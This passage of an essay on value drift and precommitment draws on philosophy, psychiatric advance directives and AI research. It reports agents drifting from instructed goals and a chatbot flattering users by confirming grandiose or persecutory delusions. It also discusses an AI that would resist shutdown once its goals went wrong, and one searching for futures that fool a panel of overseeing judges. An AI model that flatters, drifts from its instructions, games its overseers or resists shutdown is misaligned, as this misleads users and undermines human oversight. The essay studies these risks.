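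Menon and colleagues also told an agent to switch its focus from profits to emissions after 15 quarters. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits, while the version that reasons before acting usually switched. Written reasoning can evidently help a system return to a rule as well as justify ignoring it. The results come from ten runs per experiment, and developers have since released stronger models.

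They also tested an agent in a simulated emergency room, where its instructions were to put insured patients first. Messages from the administration and the deaths of critically ill patients pushed it towards treating the sickest first. An agent that drifted in this setting would be doing what most people think a hospital should do. Goal drift is a departure from instructions, so a high score does not mean that the agent has lost a goal worth keeping.

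None of these experiments recorded a system's objections to a future, had it explore that future in attractive detail, and then recorded its objections again. Howe and Carroll did test the same model at successive stages, but rewards caused the changes between stages. The agents in the fund saw market reports and emails, not an imagined future they could become attached to. There is even less evidence that lost values seldom return. In the fund, drift lasted only as long as the record an agent was working from, although the models that took over from GPT-4o mini show how drift can pass from one agent to the next through its record.

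### Changing a person's mind

Armstrong thought that an AI could seduce somebody with text alone, and that it would be more likely to succeed the more information it could convey. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and co-authors, 2026) provides some support for both ideas. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, compared AI systems with ordinary members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised live for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

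The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Earlier studies summarized in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) support this. In one set of large experiments, filling messages with facts mattered more than using a bigger model or tailoring the messages to the individual. In others, AI systems changed the minds of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The findings on tailoring conflict, since a 2024 study found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

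These experiments are relevant to the step where someone gives a reason less weight, and they suggest that facts account for much of that change. This is partly good news, because a person who changes her mind after hearing a relevant fact may have answered her objection. But a selection of facts can also mislead, as it does in the siren world. A chatbot might give the woman thirty facts about the farmhouse in the time a friend would give her three. If all thirty favour the house, she will have trouble noticing what is missing, let alone checking it.

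Persuading someone about an issue is also different from making them want a future. The AI systems in these experiments were assigned to persuade people who didn't have a future they were hoping for in mind. In ordinary use, people often arrive with a hope and ask the chatbot about it.

### Asking a chatbot what matters

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort what a person believed, how they judged what matters, or what they did. These correspond fairly well to the ways the woman's objection might fail to stop her. She could come to believe that her father is recovering, give him less weight, or sign the contract while still minding.

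The researchers could not see users' real values, so they measured only the potential for distortion. For value judgements, they measured how far a user handed moral decisions to Claude. A conversation got the lowest rating if Claude helped the user clarify their own values and offered several perspectives. It was rated moderate if the user regularly treated Claude as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they were a good person, and severe if they systematically handed over moral judgement. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the approximate rates.

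| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What a severe case involves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude. |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user leaves many decisions to Claude in several areas of life. |

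The rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the automated ratings came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would come within one level of every human rating except "severe". The data also cover only one company's chatbot, and that company's own model did the rating. Even so, at a rate of 1 in 2,100, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 such conversations daily.

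In the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, users almost always asked Claude for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable. Claude most often responded by judging somebody's character, such as calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely pushed back. Most of these conversations stayed at about the same level without escalating. The users were asking Claude to weigh their reasons for them, but nobody had recorded how they weighed those reasons beforehand, so the conversations can't show whether the weights changed.

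The researchers looked for actual distortion, using signs such as regret, and found none involving value judgements in the main sample. They did find such cases in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and those cases had lower ratings than usual. But regret is a poor way to detect value drift, because someone who regrets sending a harsh message drafted by a chatbot still holds the value she acted against. People whose values had changed most completely would show no regret, so this method would miss them.

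Users gave approving ratings more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. This could give developers who train on such ratings a reason to produce more of these conversations, even though the ratings leave out what people would want on reflection. Sharma and colleagues tested for this incentive using a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, and for each one they picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers. This had little effect on how often the answers took over the user's judgement, so the test did not show the same incentive in the scoring model. However, the researchers admit that the grader they used to classify the answers was unreliable.

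### Confirming a grand idea

The most common severe problem in these conversations concerned beliefs, and some of the examples resemble Armstrong's inspector. The chatbot had no hidden plan, but it turned doubts into confirmations by agreeing with users. In one group, users claimed to be prophets, time travellers or divine beings. Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and treated the claims as literally true, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges. After each confirmation, the users built more elaborate accounts of who they were. In another group, users who suspected that somebody was persecuting them repeatedly asked whether they were crazy, and took each reassurance as further proof of the persecution.

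Sharma and colleagues examined 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs. The most common cause was sycophancy, or flattering agreement, while fabrication was rare. Most of these conversations escalated. In the full sample, about 1 conversation in 2,100 contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements.

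This is evidence about the step where people start to disregard their doubts, but it can't show that the chatbot caused their beliefs. Some users will have already held those beliefs, and the researchers saw each conversation separately, with no comparison group of similar people who had talked to nobody. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment that gives better evidence about causes, in which Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a sycophantic AI about a real quarrel made people less willing to repair it. People in a quarrel usually have at least one reason to think they may be partly at fault, and a chatbot that agrees with them makes that reason easier to ignore.

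Most users who adopted a distorted belief showed no regret, and these conversations received a higher share of approving ratings than average. Many of these users had built explanations in which everything counted as confirmation, as Koestler did in Ukraine. Such reasoning can make a mistaken belief hard to correct, though it ought to be easier to correct than a lost value. Somebody who reasons this way can still care about his sick father, yet read a doctor's letter about him and conclude that the doctor is part of the plot.

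## Commitments made before the attraction begins

Once a believer has decided that the doctor is part of the plot, the doctor's letter can't help him. It may be easier to act before the attraction starts. In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that men who hear the Sirens sing never get home. He wants to hear them anyway, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has the men tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he asks to be let go. When he does ask, they add more rope, and they untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

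The social theorist Jon Elster used this story to analyse precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, a person binds himself when he carries out one decision now to make it more likely that he will carry out another later. The first decision must work through something outside his own mind, such as a rope or a friend with instructions, so resolving to act is not enough. It must also be easier to carry out than the later one would have been without it. Ulysses, who could not have resisted the song unaided, could still ask to be tied up before it began.

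The rope stops Ulysses from acting on his longing for the island, but he still feels it. During the song he cares as little about getting home as any other sailor would. This does no harm, because the longing ends with the song. If he had still longed for the island a month later, he could have turned the ship round. Armstrong's claim that lost values seldom return is about that harder case, where the restraint would have to last as long as the new values did.

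### The Russian who distrusted his later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a precommitment against a lasting change. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of the man who remains as somebody else. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

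Usually the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit argues that the wife could reasonably think her middle-aged husband can't release her, because she made her promise to the young man, who is no longer there to do so. An ordinary answer is that she has had only one husband, and he may withdraw his own request. The older man can also complain that he is the one who will be poor. An agent that judges everything by its present values can't settle the dispute, since it would side with the young man at twenty-five and the older one at fifty.

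A commitment does not have authority over a person's later views just because it was made first. Suppose a young landowner had made his wife promise never to let him give anything to the peasants, and in middle age he came to think this cruel. Few people would want her to keep the promise.

It seems more useful to ask why the husband changed his mind. He may have found that peasants who received land on a neighbouring estate soon lost it to moneylenders, and now want to put his own land in a trust for them. His younger self would have accepted that reason, so it answers his earlier objection to keeping the land. Or he may have grown used to living comfortably. If his wife could tell which had happened, she wouldn't need a theory of personal identity, but she has promised to refuse him in either case. She would also have to rely on his own account, and he may well cite the moneylenders even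 if his real reason is comfort.

### Leaving a question closed

Most people who fear temptation make a resolution instead of signing a document. The philosopher Richard Holton thinks temptation usually works by changing what a person judges best. A man who has sworn off cigarettes and lights one anyway often believes by then that this one will do no harm. As Liberman (2016) explains in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Holton thinks this happens because people who expect to give in dislike believing that they are about to do something foolish, so they come to believe that it isn't foolish.

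In Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, a resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. They keep it mainly by not reconsidering it, though they can still rehearse it by reminding themselves of it and the reasons for it. Reconsidering means suspending the resolution while they weigh the matter again, which Holton compares to removing the bolts from a sluice gate. Someone who did so only to feel the force of the water may then be unable to hold it back.

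Holton draws on Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could ring a bell and get one cookie, or wait for an adult and get two. Children gave in sooner when they could see either the one cookie or the two. Those who waited longest covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Holton also cites evidence that dwelling on the benefits of holding out can make people more likely to give in, at least when those benefits are not much larger than the pleasure of yielding. If so, the woman should not go over her worries about her father while standing in the farmhouse garden.

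Some of Holton's other evidence is now in doubt. He relied on experiments in which self-control seemed to tire people out, as exercise tires a muscle, but Hagger and colleagues (2016) repeated one of these in 23 laboratories and found almost no effect. This matters less for attachment, because Holton had noted that the experiments gave no evidence that willpower works by blocking reconsideration.

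Refusing to reconsider a resolution is sometimes unreasonable. Holton gives the example of someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and finds after one day that the thirst is far worse than expected. Carrying on would be mere stubbornness. Someone who discovers that a resolution rested on a false belief may also drop it without being weak-willed, unless the discovery is a rationalisation produced by the desire the resolution was meant to resist. The difference between a real discovery and a rationalisation is very close to the difference between answering an objection and overriding it.

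If the woman resolved in January, for good reasons, not to move more than an hour from her father while he was ill, she should reconsider in April if he has recovered, but not if the only new fact is that she loves the garden.

It is puzzling how a resolution can justify anything. Holton imagines a young, healthy smoker who wants to give up soon. She has no reason to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop next week, but she apparently has one if she has resolved to stop today. Yet people can't normally create a reason to do something just by intending to do it. Holton answers that a habit of not reconsidering resolutions can be reasonable because people who have it are better at achieving their long-term aims. The habit can be reasonable even if the smoker would sensibly decide to smoke once she reconsidered.

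*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) offers another answer, which is that people should take disagreement with their own past judgement seriously. A toy calculation shows how this might work. Suppose the woman is right about houses 80 per cent of the time when she isn't attached to one and 60 per cent of the time when she is, that her errors are independent, and that buying and not buying are equally likely to be right. When her January and April judgements conflict, the January one is right with probability

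(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73.

If she had learned enough by April to be right 90 per cent of the time despite her attachment, the figure would fall to 0.31. The calculation helps only if one of the judgements is correct. If she has come to care less about being near her father, both judgements may be accurate reports of what she values.

Liberman doubts that resolutions would work as Holton describes them. Holton's later book treats a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to reconsider it. Liberman argues that temptation will undermine both. If it seems to the woman that she has a strong reason to buy the farmhouse, and she can sensibly buy it only by reconsidering, it will also seem to her that she has an equally strong reason to reconsider. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire to keep the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023)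 argues that neither version is enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid, and recommends becoming the sort of person who isn't tempted. That is good advice for someone who has years to follow it. For a large decision only weeks away, these criticisms favour Elster's external devices, which, like the ropes that bound Ulysses, hold even if the person changes their mind.

### Rules for when the argument seems sound

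In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a stricter kind of rule, the ethical injunction, which forbids an act even when it seems to be the right thing to do. He argues that if someone concludes that they should rob a bank for the greater good, they are more likely to have reasoned badly than to have found a real exception. People run on what he calls "corrupted hardware", and some acts have rare but disastrous results that the planner hasn't imagined.

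To use invented figures, suppose that breaking a certain rule is right on one occasion in 10,000. A person recognises every such occasion, but also wrongly convinces themselves that they should break the rule on one occasion in 100. When they are convinced, they are right only about 1 per cent of the time.

If they put that 1 per cent into their calculation and did whatever came out best, even so small a chance might seem to justify the robbery, provided they believed the prize was a perfect society. Yudkowsky replies that reasoning about one's own errors can go wrong too. He imagines an unfinished AI system with a rule that it must shut down if it ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right. The shutdown has to be automatic, because a system whose goals had already gone wrong would probably calculate that it should keep running. He admitted that he didn't yet know the mathematics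 needed to build such a system.

Yudkowsky is not sure that any such rule should be absolute. In the Second World War, saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman had caught them on board but let them stay because he believed they were hiding from the Gestapo. The saboteurs decided not to warn him, and eighteen people died in the sinking. Yudkowsky doubts that Germany would have got the bomb anyway, but says he can't condemn them. He is firmer that people should work out whether they are wiser than their ethics before they are really tempted.

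A rule can also change what other people do. LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* gives the example of a priest who never reveals what he hears in confession. Reporting a planned murder looks better in any single case, but if priests did this, people planning murders would stop confessing to them. Similarly, an estate agent who knows the woman never signs anything within a month of a viewing has less reason to press her.

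Injunctions work best against a single, recognisable act, but attachment may advance through small concessions, none of which looks like breaking a rule. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes such a case in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to commit murder. He accepts because he could give the money to charity and would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody. At first he is willing to take only five pills, but after those five he cares a little less about non-violence and is willing to take another five. If he keeps reasoning this way, he ends up with a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to kill.

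Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit before he starts. He could swear to stop at five pills, or give a friend his most valuable possessions to destroy if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an option because it stands out. The limit has to stand out too, or Gandhi could always argue for moving it slightly. "No overnight moves away from Dad while he is ill" would be a better fence for the woman than "no more than two hours and ten minutes away". The friend has the same job as the Russian's wife, but with the advantage of only having to count pills.

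### Trials of psychiatric advance directives

Psychiatrists have tested something like these commitments with patients. *Advance statements in mental healthcare* (Lasalvia, Patuzzo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several kinds. In a psychiatric advance directive, people write down while they are well how they want to be treated in a crisis. A joint crisis plan is one that they and their care team agree on together. In a self-binding directive, they ask staff to admit or treat them even if they refuse at the time. People sometimes call all of these Ulysses contracts, but the name fits self-binding directives best.

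Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, followed 394 adults in Lyon, Paris and Marseille who had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar I disorder and had been hospitalised against their will in the previous year. The researchers randomly assigned 196 to receive a directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness who is employed to support others. The form covered treatment preferences, early signs of relapse and ways of coping. The other 198 received their usual care and were free to write a directive.

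Over the next year, 27.0 per cent of the first group had at least one compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 per cent of the second (p = .007). The proportions with any psychiatric admission, voluntary or compulsory, did not clearly differ (35.7 and 39.9 per cent). Tinland and colleagues suggest that the directives may have made people more willing to go into hospital voluntarily.

In the first group, 107 people completed a directive, but only 29 used it in a crisis, and staff complied with it in 22 cases. At the second group's rate, about 78 people in the first group would have been admitted compulsorily, 25 more than the 53 who were. Even if each of the 22 directives had prevented a compulsory admission, they wouldn't quite account for the difference. Talking to a peer worker, or thinking in advance about a crisis, may have helped as much as the document. The true effect could also be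 smaller, since the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 people to 43. The psychiatrists knew which group each patient was in, which may have influenced whom they admitted by force.

Other trials have been less encouraging. Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) tested joint crisis plans with 569 people in England and found compulsory admission rates of 18 per cent with a plan and 20 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found signs that some clinicians had not carried out the planning properly. A 2019 meta-analysis of five trials by Molyneaux and colleagues, which predates the French trial, found that crisis planning reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25 per cent (confidence interval 7 to 39 per cent). Smith, Namsaba and colleagues (2026) still cite this figure in *Implementing Advance Choice Documents (ACDs) to reduce coercion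 in care*. But *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* reports that when reviewers grouped crisis plans with other kinds of shared decision-making, they found only a weak association with fewer compulsory admissions across six trials.

These trials provide fairly good evidence that planning for a crisis can help, but they hardly test whether binding oneself does. The French directives had no formal legal framework, and the researchers counted compulsory admissions as failures, though someone with a self-binding directive may want to be admitted that way. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites a study by Scholten and colleagues in which stakeholders in three European countries supported self-binding directives and worried little, if at all, about the possibility, raised by Parfit, that the past and present self might be different people.

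Even if they are right about illness, they may not be right about attachment. A manic episode can look much like attachment. The person has a plan that seems wonderful, dismisses its drawbacks, and may feel that they have never seen things so clearly. But most episodes end, and the person can then say whether they are glad that others held them to the directive. Doctors can also assess whether someone has the capacity to make decisions, as they did before anyone joined the French trial. The woman who wants the farmhouse would pass any such assessment, and if she has come to care less about her father, she may never thank the friend who stopped her.

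### The case for letting values change

A binding commitment can stop people from learning that they were wrong. They can't exempt their mistaken values from it, because they don't know which ones are mistaken. The commitment also takes effect only once they disagree with it. If Koestler had made his friends promise in 1931 to keep him in the Communist Party whatever he said later, he would have told them that any future doubts would be signs of corruption. The promise would then have required them to refuse to let him leave in 1938.

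The young Russian may be in the same position. He has pictured the peasants on their own land and himself as the man who gave it to them, and he is arranging things so that he never has to hear an objection. A defender of commitments made "before the attraction begins" must mean before this particular attraction, since everyone already has others.

Some writers in the effective altruism and rationalist communities think that any resistance to value drift is confused. They say people who resist it are attached to the values they happen to have now and afraid of impermanence. In their view, anyone who truly cares about altruism will keep choosing it, and someone who stops has probably learned something or adapted to new circumstances. They also argue that becoming an altruist would itself have looked like drift to the altruist's earlier self.

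The sceptics are right that change is often an improvement and that an earlier self has no automatic authority, but people can also change without good reason. Somebody living near San Francisco noticed that they had become less angry about extreme inequality, and thought this was because they saw it every day rather than because they had reconsidered. One of the sceptics answered that a person who worries about such a change still has the old value. That may be true at first, but if the worry fades too, the person will have lost the value without ever having had a reason to give it up.

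The charge of mere attachment also applies too widely. All values have causes, and most could have turned out differently, so if that made a value not worth protecting, no value would be. Someone who thinks people should let their values change with their circumstances is also recommending a value, and would presumably be sorry to lose it.

### Commitments that leave room to learn

The objection is very strong against a promise that covers everything for ever, like the one the Russian asked of his wife, but weaker against narrower commitments. The woman could decide in January not to sign anything until 30 days after her last visit to a house. If her enthusiasm halved every week without new visits, only about 5 per cent would be left by then. A delay fails if the enthusiasm doesn't fade, and it may make things worse if she spends the month looking at photographs of the garden. She will also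 sometimes lose a house she would have been right to buy because of the delay.

An expiry date limits how long a person's earlier decision can bind her. If her resolution lapses after a year unless she renews it, a mistaken rule can bind her for only a year. The Russian could have made his wife's promise last for five years after he inherited, which would have covered the first shock of being rich. But a person whose values have changed permanently can wait for the commitment to expire.

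She could also name in advance the conditions that would release her, such as a good nurse who visits every day, or her father saying without prompting that he would like to spend his summers in the country. Some effective altruists suggest writing a letter to one's future self that lists the kinds of change one would accept, like those that come from learning more moral philosophy. This list applies the definition of answering an objection, because she writes down what she would accept while she is still free of the attachment. It can't include good reasons she hasn't thought of, so she might let a friend with no stake in the sale judge any that come up later.

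Finally, she could restrict only the acts she can't undo. She might rent the farmhouse for six months and keep her flat, while staying free to visit, argue and change her mind. This leaves the most room for learning, although it isn't always obvious which acts are irreversible. Even if she can give up the lease, she can't get the six months back if her father dies that winter. Waiting can also be irreversible, as it would be for peasants who grew old while a cautious landowner made sure of his ideals.

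## Checks on the judgement while the future is being considered

If the woman rents the farmhouse for six months, she can still change her mind, but she will be living in the place most likely to sway her. She needs some way to check her judgement while she is there, as does anyone who has to look at a future before choosing it. Armstrong's post warning about becoming enamoured of a future also lists some possible checks.

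### Armstrong's four kinds of solution

*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* briefly describes four kinds of approach. People could reduce errors in the process by which values develop, for example by finding out how an AI can build a successor and be sure it keeps the same goals. They could solve most of the problem in advance by specifying the correct values. They could keep the process from getting too far from its starting point, for example by designing an AI to have little effect on the world. Or they could find out what bad stopping points have in common and avoid those points.

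The woman could reduce errors by ringing her father's doctor instead of guessing how he is. This would do little if his illness had come to bother her less, because that change might not involve any mistake in reasoning.

If she specified her values in advance, she would decide in January exactly how much weight to give her father's care relative to a garden, and a month of daydreaming couldn't change that. But she would have to get the weight right the first time, for every house and every stage of his illness. Staying close to her starting point could mean looking only at homes within an hour of him. That would limit how much she could lose, but it would also prevent her from discovering that she would be happier in the country.

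Knowing the signs of a bad stopping point would help the woman if she noticed that an objection had disappeared although she had learned nothing new. Armstrong recalled in the comments that he had once suggested another sign, that the final values are much simpler than human values. This sign would apply to someone who settles a conflict between culture and freedom by dropping freedom, but not to the woman, whose values get no simpler if she cares more about gardens and less about her father.

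### Keeping the result tied to the start

Armstrong later returned to the idea of staying near the starting point in *Values determined by “stopping” properties*. He calls a stopping rule local if it depends only on the situation when the process stops, not on where the process began or how it got there. He argues that a local rule puts no limit on how far values can move, even under very mild pressure.

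He illustrates this with a game between two greedy and short-sighted players. In a slightly tidied version, each names a whole number from 0 to 100. Both receive the lower number in euros, and a player who alone named the lower number gets two euros more. They start at 100 each. One drops to 99 to collect 101 euros, and the other then drops to 98 to collect 100 instead of 99. They keep undercutting each other until they reach 0 and 1, where neither can gain by changing numbers. One player leaves with two euros and the other with nothing, although every move looked like an improvement to the player who made it.

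Armstrong prefers to penalize ending up too far from the original values. He would also remove any incentive to rig the process, but he points out that removing the incentive only replaces a steered process with a random walk. This reduces the likely drift, though a random walk still has no tendency to return to where it started. After 10,000 equal steps, a steered process could be 10,000 steps away, while a random walk along a line would typically be about 100 steps away.

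He doubts that it would be enough to forbid some methods of influence, such as coercion, or to allow only relaxed conversation. Somebody would have to define these terms, and a rule that protects people from one another may not protect them from a powerful AI. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what would happen if a pleasant ten-minute chat and brainwashing became the same thing. Most people approve of the chat and condemn the brainwashing, and they have never needed a rule for telling the two apart.

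A penalty for distance requires a way to measure it. One commenter argued that distance and badness are different things, and would not mind if future people gave up nature, literature and democracy, so long as they were happy and suffered little. Armstrong suggested measuring distance by what the change would cost. If U is the old set of values and V the new one, then

d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U).

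E_U(U) and E_V(U) both measure how well things are expected to go, judged by the old values. E_U(U) is the expectation if someone with the old values is in charge, and E_V(U) is the expectation if someone with the new values is.

By her January values, the woman scored staying at 0 and moving at −5. If she turns into someone who would move, the distance is 5. If she comes to love the garden but would still stay for her father's sake, the distance is 0, because staying is still the better choice by her January values. If, as in an earlier version of the story, a good nurse and summers at the farmhouse would raise moving to +1 by those values, the January woman would move too, and the distance is again 0. So this measure would penalise her for overriding her objection, but not for moving once it had been answered.

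Oddly, if the farmhouse were not for sale, the measure would show no distance between the two versions of her, however much she had changed, because both would stay put. Another commenter made the similar point that what a set of values recommends depends on what things cost. The measure also requires someone to keep an accurate record of her January values and apply it to facts that nobody knew in January.

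Armstrong has since worked on that last difficulty, calling it concept extrapolation, which means extending an old concept to situations it was not made for. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he says that some cases are trivial, since a car painted a slightly different colour is still a car, but that it may be very unclear what to do when the whole way of describing the world changes. The woman objected that she would be too far from her father. If he could appear in her kitchen every evening as a lifelike projection, someone would have to decide whether that counted as being near him.

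A more basic disagreement is about whether the old values deserve this protection. Armstrong thinks that if a future is good, people should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable, though perhaps odd in some ways. Yudkowsky had already argued that they might not be able to tell.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. In one of his examples, a man called Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped, but the AI can see from the history of Fred's mind that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, so the AI would not count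 the murder as something he really wants. An AI that could trace how a decision was made could tell whether the woman had answered her objection or overridden it, which she may be unable to tell herself.

The plan could work as designed and still turn out badly, so Yudkowsky considered letting somebody look at the predicted outcome before the AI started. The programmers might look themselves, or appoint a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would send back only a yes or a no. Yudkowsky had not decided whether the plan needed such a judge, and thought setting one up safely would be difficult.

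He allowed the judge to stop the future but not to edit it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. A judge who could ask for changes would be personally choosing humanity's future. After a refusal, the programmers could try another starting point, for example by extrapolating from an idealised human with a push towards altruism. He thought they should get at least three tries. Choosing among three outcomes gives them about 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3), while choosing among sixteen would give them 4.

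Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives another reason to limit the tries. It warns that if a project needed a dozen, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a sound method produces a good plan 50 per cent of the time and a visibly bad one 49 per cent of the time, while a poor method produces a good plan 1 per cent of the time and a visibly bad one 98 per cent of the time. With either method, the remaining 1 per cent of plans are bad but look good. Suppose also that the programmers think they are equally likely to have a sound method or a poor one.

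If someone's first plan passes, the chance that it is bad anyway is about 4 per cent. If the first two plans fail and the third passes, the chance is about 8 per cent. If eleven fail and the twelfth passes, it is 49 per cent, because eleven failures make it almost certain that the person's method is poor.

The judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good future. Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine Americans of 1800 inspecting the America of 2000. The abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he expects that most of them would still recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He thinks any good future is guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people today. A judge who applied Armstrong's standard strictly might therefore veto such a future.

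Yudkowsky worried more about horror, and about judges tempted to meddle, than about judges falling in love with a future. But one of his cases shows how attraction might work. He imagines a future in which adults let infants develop in whatever direction the infants' minds take them, so that some never become human in any ordinary sense. The Last Judge sees the weeping parents, reads wise-sounding philosophical justifications, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. The judge already objects to the parents' grief, and has to read the justifications to find out whether they resolve that objection or only make the judge feel it less.

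Looking at the future can change the judge just as much when they are restricted to a one-bit answer, because that restriction only limits how much they can alter the future.

A judge wiser than any living person might get round this. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* examines a version in which the AI's designers give the off switch to an extrapolated person, someone as he would be with far more knowledge and understanding. They start with a man called Steve, but because they have misunderstood what a human mind is, the result isn't quite Steve. It knows this and feels uneasy about overruling real humans, so it approves the launch. Steve himself wouldn't have stopped them either, because he doesn't see the problem. If the designers also require the judge to approve of the procedure that created him, they rule out every judge who can see what is wrong with it. The AI's own goals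 may contain the same mistake.

The post adds that people under pressure may not listen to the judge. A team racing a dangerous rival might conclude that a judge who kept saying no was broken, and disconnect him. The post also compares an off switch to a seat belt, which makes a driver safer unless he thinks it makes him invulnerable.

### More judges with different views of the future

Appointing several judges would reduce the risk that one person's weakness decides the matter. A commenter under Armstrong's 2015 post noted that engineers run several copies of a process that might go wrong, and suggested keeping one version of an AI as a reference while another changed. Armstrong replied that groups converge too. Agreement in a human group may mean something because its members have raised more options and argued about them, but he said people had no real reason to expect these benefits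 in groups of AIs unless they could identify what produces them.

Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five judges would be fooled by 10 per cent of bad futures, and a future goes ahead only if all five approve. If their mistakes are independent, they will all approve about one bad future in 100,000. But if half of the futures that fool any one judge exploit a weakness that everyone shares, about 5 per cent of bad futures will fool the whole panel, and a panel of a hundred would do no better. An AI searching for a future that the panel will approve would look for those cases.

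Requiring unanimity also increases the share of good futures rejected by mistake. If each of the five judges independently rejects 10 per cent of good futures, together they will reject 41 per cent.

Judges who read different descriptions of a future should share fewer weaknesses. One might read about the farmhouse garden, another about the lane in January, and a third only about the heating bills. If all three approve, a charming account of the garden can't be the whole reason. Their agreement is less reassuring if a single AI wrote all the descriptions, since it could make each one appealing in its own way. The judges may also all long to live in the country, and so give the heating bills too little weight.

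A judge who sees only the recorded objections and the replies to them is much less exposed to the attraction. Someone who has never seen the garden can easily tell that "it doesn't feel so far any more" doesn't answer the objection that the drive takes four hours. But this judge can't spot dry rot that nobody listed, and has to trust that whoever wrote the replies told the truth and left nothing out.

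Running several reflections in parallel means letting different people, or copies of one mind, think separately and then comparing their conclusions. It would be best to find out how far they agree before reading the conclusions, so that a persuasive one doesn't sway the person comparing them. Disagreement would show that the conclusion depended on how it was reached. Agreement is weaker evidence, because people who share a bias may all reach the same wrong conclusion. It would mean more if they had started with very different opinions.

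These methods have different weaknesses, so there is some reason to combine them. Someone has to examine the envisioned future to find unexpected faults, while someone who hasn't examined it checks what has happened to the faults people already expected.

### An illustration with the farmhouse

Here is one way such a combination might work. In January, before she sees the house, the woman writes down her objections and what would answer each. In April she adds what she has found out. She gives the list and the supporting documents to a friend who has seen neither the house nor any photographs of it.

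| Her objection in January | What would answer it | What she has in April | Her friend's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| My father is ill and four hours away. | Someone trained sees him every day, and he is content with that. | A nurse comes on weekdays, and the drive seems shorter now. | Not answered |
| The house may need expensive repairs. | A surveyor I choose puts them below £20,000. | Her surveyor's report estimates £14,000. | Answered |
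| I would have to give up my job. | My employer agrees in writing that I can work from there. | A signed letter from her employer. | Answered |
| I might be lonely in winter. | I spend two weeks there in bad weather and still want it. | Two neighbours told her they love the winters. | Not answered |

She may add objections after a visit, because looking can reveal real faults, but she may not cross any out herself. If an unforeseen change gives her a reason to drop one, such as a cousin moving in with her father, her friend should judge that reason without hearing about the garden.

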